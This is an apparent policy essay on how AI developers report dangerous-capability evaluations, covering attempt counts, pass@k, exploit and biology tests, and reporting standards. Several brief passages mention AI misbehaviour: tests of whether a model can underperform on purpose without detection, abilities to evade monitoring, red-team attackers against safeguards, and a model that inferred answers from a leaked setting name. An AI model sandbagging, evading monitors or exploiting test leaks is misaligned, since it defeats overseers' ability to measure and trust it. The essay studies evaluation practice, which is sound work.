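The missing count matters a good deal for OSS-Fuzz. In this test, Anthropic gives the model an entry point into an up-to-date open-source program and asks it to find a flaw, with no hint about where one might be, and begin turning it into an exploit. Mythos 5.1 earned the top grade on 17 of roughly 830 entry points. Anthropic calls this a step up from Mythos 5, which earned the top grade 13 times, and Opus 5, which earned it 4 times. If Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were equally good and made equally many attempts, chance alone would give Mythos 5.1 at least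 17 of their combined 30 top grades about 29% of the time. The lead over Opus 5 is much harder to attribute to chance.

If each entry point got a single attempt, ten attempts each might have left the total at 17 or raised it to about 155. The total would have stayed at 17 if the model always succeeds on the same 17 entry points and never on others, and risen to about 155 if every entry point is equally hard. If each entry point already got ten attempts, the 17 may include most of the successes that retries could add.

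Another Anthropic test checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by DNA-synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens and, according to a caption, did so exactly once. This gives the number of successes, c, but not the number of attempts, n, and one success in five attempts would be a very different result from one in a hundred. Anthropic doubts that a good score on this test means the designs would work, and it plans to drop the test.

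Readers can learn more when a report shows individual runs, as Anthropic's does for its RNA design test. The model studies a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of others and designs new sequences that should score highly. Anthropic set two benchmarks for the model's average performance, the 75th percentile of 57 human participants and the best participant. It reports that the model passed only the first. But one of the eight runs beat the best human at prediction, so the model would have passed both benchmarks on that part of the test if Anthropic had counted the best of the eight runs instead of the average. Anthropic also left runs below the human median off one chart, but because it states that there were eight runs, readers can count the dots and see how many are missing.

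OpenAI's biology results are harder to check, and more depends on them. OpenAI judged Astra to have reached the highest danger level for hacking, so more attempts at the hacking tests could hardly have raised that rating. In biology, Astra scored below the thresholds on all four of the design tests that OpenAI now relies on, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as "Critical". In one of these tests, SHP2, the model predicts how mutations change the activity of a human protein. OpenAI reports "the maximum result", 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, but does not explain what it is the maximum of. It could be the best of several attempts, or the higher of two model versions' scores, since a version without safety training scored 0.35.

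On another of the four tests, predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, against a threshold of 0.600. These close scores suggest that more attempts would change little. Anthropic's version of the test has eight plotted runs per condition, so readers can check the spread directly.

Readers can sometimes infer an unreported attempt count from the scores. OpenAI's virology test has 322 questions, and a response gets credit only if it is completely right. Astra scored 55.78%, which is 179.6 questions, so the score can't come from one grade per question. It can't come from a single majority vote per question either, although OpenAI used such votes for multiple-choice biology in 2025. Five attempts at every question would fit, with 898 successes in 1,610. OpenAI also published a score of 63.11% that counts refusals as successes, and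 five is the smallest number of attempts that matches both figures. This is still a guess, because the scores also might not match a whole number of questions out of 322 if OpenAI had dropped a few. Reports should state the attempt count so that readers don't have to infer it.

Both companies describe attempts more fully when they test safeguards. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker made eight runs against each model, with up to 400 calls per run. OpenAI goes further and plots how often its models resist an attacker who gets n attempts, counting one harmful answer as a failure. This is one minus the attacker's pass@k, with k equal to n. For tests of whether Astra can underperform on purpose without detection, OpenAI reports three samples per question and 95% intervals. Incentives may explain part of the difference, since surviving many attacks makes a model look safe, while many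 attempts at a dangerous task can only make it look more capable.

### What 250 Firefox runs leave open

Anthropic's Firefox test is a good one to audit because Anthropic states the number of attempts (n) and the result is a simple pass or fail. Claude Opus 4.6 had found crashes in Firefox 147, all since fixed, which Anthropic sorted into 50 categories. Each model got five attempts per category, or 250 in all. The model works on the browser's JavaScript engine, without some of the defences that surround the engine in the real browser. To succeed, it has to turn a crash into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere.

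Pass@1 is the number of successes divided by the 250 attempts. Pass@5 is the share of categories with at least one success, so it depends on how the successes are distributed. With five attempts per category, Opus 5's 131 successes could fall in as few as 27 categories or as many as all 50. The table gives the lowest and highest possible pass@5 for all three models.

| | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
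|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, of 250 | 245 | 221 | 131 |
| Pass@1 | 98.0% | 88.4% | 52.4% |
| Lowest possible pass@5 | 98% | 90% | 54% |
| Highest possible pass@5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Categories where all five attempts succeeded | 45–49 | 21–44 | 0–26 |

The missing attempt counts make almost no difference for Mythos 5.1, which nearly always succeeds, but they are essential for interpreting Opus 5's result. Mythos 5.1 leads by 46 points at one attempt, but at five it could still lead by 46 points or trail by two. Someone attacking a private copy of a browser can easily make five attempts, so a reader can't tell whether Mythos 5.1, the newer model, makes attacks possible that Opus 5 couldn't carry out or mostly saves the attacker a few retries.

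The uncertainty begins at k = 2. Opus 5's pass@2 could be anywhere from 53% to 82%, and its pass@3 from 53% to 96%.

Partial results favour the higher end. Anthropic gives half credit for register control, a step on the way to running the attacker's own code. Opus 5 got at least that far in 218 attempts (87.2%), 87 of which stopped short of running the code. By the same packing argument, those 218 attempts must cover at least 44 of the 50 categories. It would be odd for a model to get at least partway in 44 categories and finish in only 27, though the totals don't rule it out.

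Readers could calculate pass@k for up to five attempts if reports gave six more numbers per model, the counts of categories with zero, one, two, three, four and five successes. If Opus 5's counts were 8, 7, 9, 8, 8 and 10, they would add up to 50 categories and 131 successes, and would give a pass@2 of 69%, a pass@3 of 77% and a pass@5 of 84%.

Even those numbers would need an explanation, because attempts that start from different categories may exploit the same flaw. The categories are only starting points, and part of the task is to survey the available crashes and choose a promising one. Exploiting one flaw from 50 starting points demonstrates less ability than exploiting 50 different flaws. Anthropic dealt with this in its earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview by also giving results with the top two bugs removed. The description of the September test has no such breakdown, so a full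 set of category counts should come with the number of distinct flaws the model exploited.

### What STREAM and the law ask for

STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, would already improve many of these entries. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, though its designers think extending it to hacking would be fairly easy. Under its checklist, developers should state the number of test items, the scoring method, the exact model version and which safeguards were active. They should describe elicitation in sufficient detail, which for repeated attempts would have to include the sampling settings and the limits on each run. They should report representative scores, such as the mean or maximum, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs.

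The STREAM checklist has no item for per-task results. Anthropic's Firefox section gives the number of items, the number of runs and a representative score, but Opus 5's pass@5 could still be anywhere between 54% and 100%. A developer could add an error bar and meet every performance item except the one on alternative test conditions without narrowing that range. STREAM is a general reporting standard, and per-task counts would be a small addition to it.

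The standard calls for more information about verdicts than most companies give. A developer should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, what evidence would overturn its conclusion, and whether it registered those conditions in advance. It should also disclose how much time its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

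Legal requirements are broader and vaguer. Anthropic says its internal compliance framework covers the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Companies that sign the European code agree to elicit capabilities about as well as a likely misuser could, but the code doesn't specify a number of attempts. Companies send the detailed evaluation results to the EU's AI Office. The public may get only a summary, with sensitive material removed, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

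California's law, signed in September 2025, is aimed more at the public. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full version for five years. A summary can satisfy the law without mentioning n or k. NIST, the US standards agency, also issues voluntary guidance on benchmark evaluations.

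An outsider who wants attempt counts therefore depends mostly on the developer's goodwill. A European regulator is better placed. If a company promised to match a likely attacker's elicitation, the regulator can reasonably ask how many attempts the company thinks that attacker would make.

### One row per task

A developer could answer most of an outsider's questions about attempts with one small spreadsheet per test. The rows below are invented and show four exercises from a hacking suite with a two-hour limit on each attempt.

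| Exercise | Started | Excluded | Counted (n) | Succeeded (c) | Refused | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A07 | 21 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| A12 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| A19 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| A31 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

From n and c, a reader can calculate that the average pass@1 for these exercises is 19%, pass@10 is 38% and pass@20 is 50%. The other columns distinguish failures that look the same on a pass@k curve. A07 and A19 both have zero successes. On A07 the model usually ran out of time, so the obvious next step is to try a longer limit. On A19 it refused in 19 of 20 attempts, so the zero reflects the safeguards and gives almost no evidence about ability.

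A column for refusals also removes a common obstacle to comparing results. SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied OpenAI's virology questions, also tested Astra on them and got 57.8%. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its score, while OpenAI publishes one score that counts them as failures (55.78%) and another that counts them as successes (63.11%). The gap between OpenAI's scores implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions. Excluding those refusals would make OpenAI's score about 60%. The remaining two-point difference must have another cause, perhaps that SecureBio tested a pre-release version.

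Some information applies to the whole test and belongs above the table:

- the model version, and which safeguards were switched off
- the temperature and other sampling settings, and whether the software ever reused a stored response
- the limits on tokens, time and steps, with the average that attempts actually used
- the rule for combining attempts, and how the evaluators treated exclusions and doubtful successes

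Doubtful successes need a sentence or two of explanation, because a table column can't show what happened. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that one instead. OpenAI kept the benchmark's score at 100% but warned that such recall might have inflated it. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI is now retiring, some earlier versions of the model saw "single_true" in the name of a setting and worked out that only one of five candidates was correct. Readers need to know how often such cases occurred and whether the score includes them.

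The developer should also publish the k and threshold it chose, its reasons for both, and evidence that it settled them before the test. The simplest evidence is a threshold repeated from an earlier report. Anthropic repeated its thresholds for the RNA test. It had found measures that distinguish recent models better, but it kept applying the benchmarks to the original measures and reported the new ones alongside them.

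Precise attempt counts don't explain a verdict when no threshold exists. Anthropic released the next version of the model in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's second danger level for biology, but wanted to know what higher score would have changed that decision. The same question applies to the September report. Mythos 5.1 passed at least the first benchmark on both design tests relevant to that level, and Anthropic still ruled the level out, mainly because experts found the model weak at producing new ideas and poor at judging plans. That verdict may well be right, but it rests on expert judgement, so the number of runs would not have changed it.

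Finally, the report should include the pass@k curve, with an interval, because few readers will calculate it. If a company can publish details for only some of its tests, it should start with those that support a rule-out claim. The exact score matters less when the company already concedes that a model is dangerous and applies the matching safeguards. For example, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, just over the 0.80 mark. A different way of combining attempts might have put the score below the mark, but Anthropic was already treating the model as having reached that danger level.

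### Cost, secrecy and outside attestation

Publishing the counts takes very little effort. Running more attempts costs money, though often less than one might expect. Anthropic allowed a million tokens for each attempt at the RNA test, so going from eight attempts to 100 would use up to 92 million more. At the November list price of $40 per million output tokens, that would cost at most about $3,700, provided the allowance covers every token billed. Long hacking exercises are much more expensive, but a developer that can afford only five attempts can still publish all five results.

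Secrecy is a more serious objection for some tests. A list of which stages of making a weapon the model handles best would help someone decide what to ask it. Coded task names solve most of this problem, as long as the order of the codes doesn't follow the order of the stages. The codes should stay the same from one report to the next, so readers can see whether a new model solves tasks that the old one never did. Public benchmarks such as ExploitBench have little need for codes.

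A company that won't release even coded rows can publish a tally of how many tasks had zero successes, one success and so on, as in the Firefox example. The tally gives the whole pass@k curve without linking any result to a task. If every task had n attempts, a reader with exact values of pass@k for every k from 1 to n can work backwards to the tally, starting with the tasks that were never solved. A company willing to publish the exact curve therefore has no secrecy reason to withhold the tally. However, readers can't use the tally to compare two models on the same task.

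For anything more sensitive, the developer can instead use a statement from an independent body, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend. Both September reports already include outside statements, but for a different purpose. METR used ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and one other source that it could not disclose. It said it was not verifying whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. The UK AI Security Institute measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not directly test whether Astra succeeds at this and could not complete its tests of the model as an agent.

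A statement would have to be narrower and more definite to replace published counts. The outside body would need the log of every run the developer started, including runs the developer later excluded. It could then confirm the number of attempts, recalculate the score, check that k and the threshold were set before the test, and read a sample of the failures. Most of this is clerical work that might take a few days per test, and it requires no judgement about whether the model is dangerous. The developer still chooses the body and controls its access, so the statement should also list anything the body asked for but did not get.
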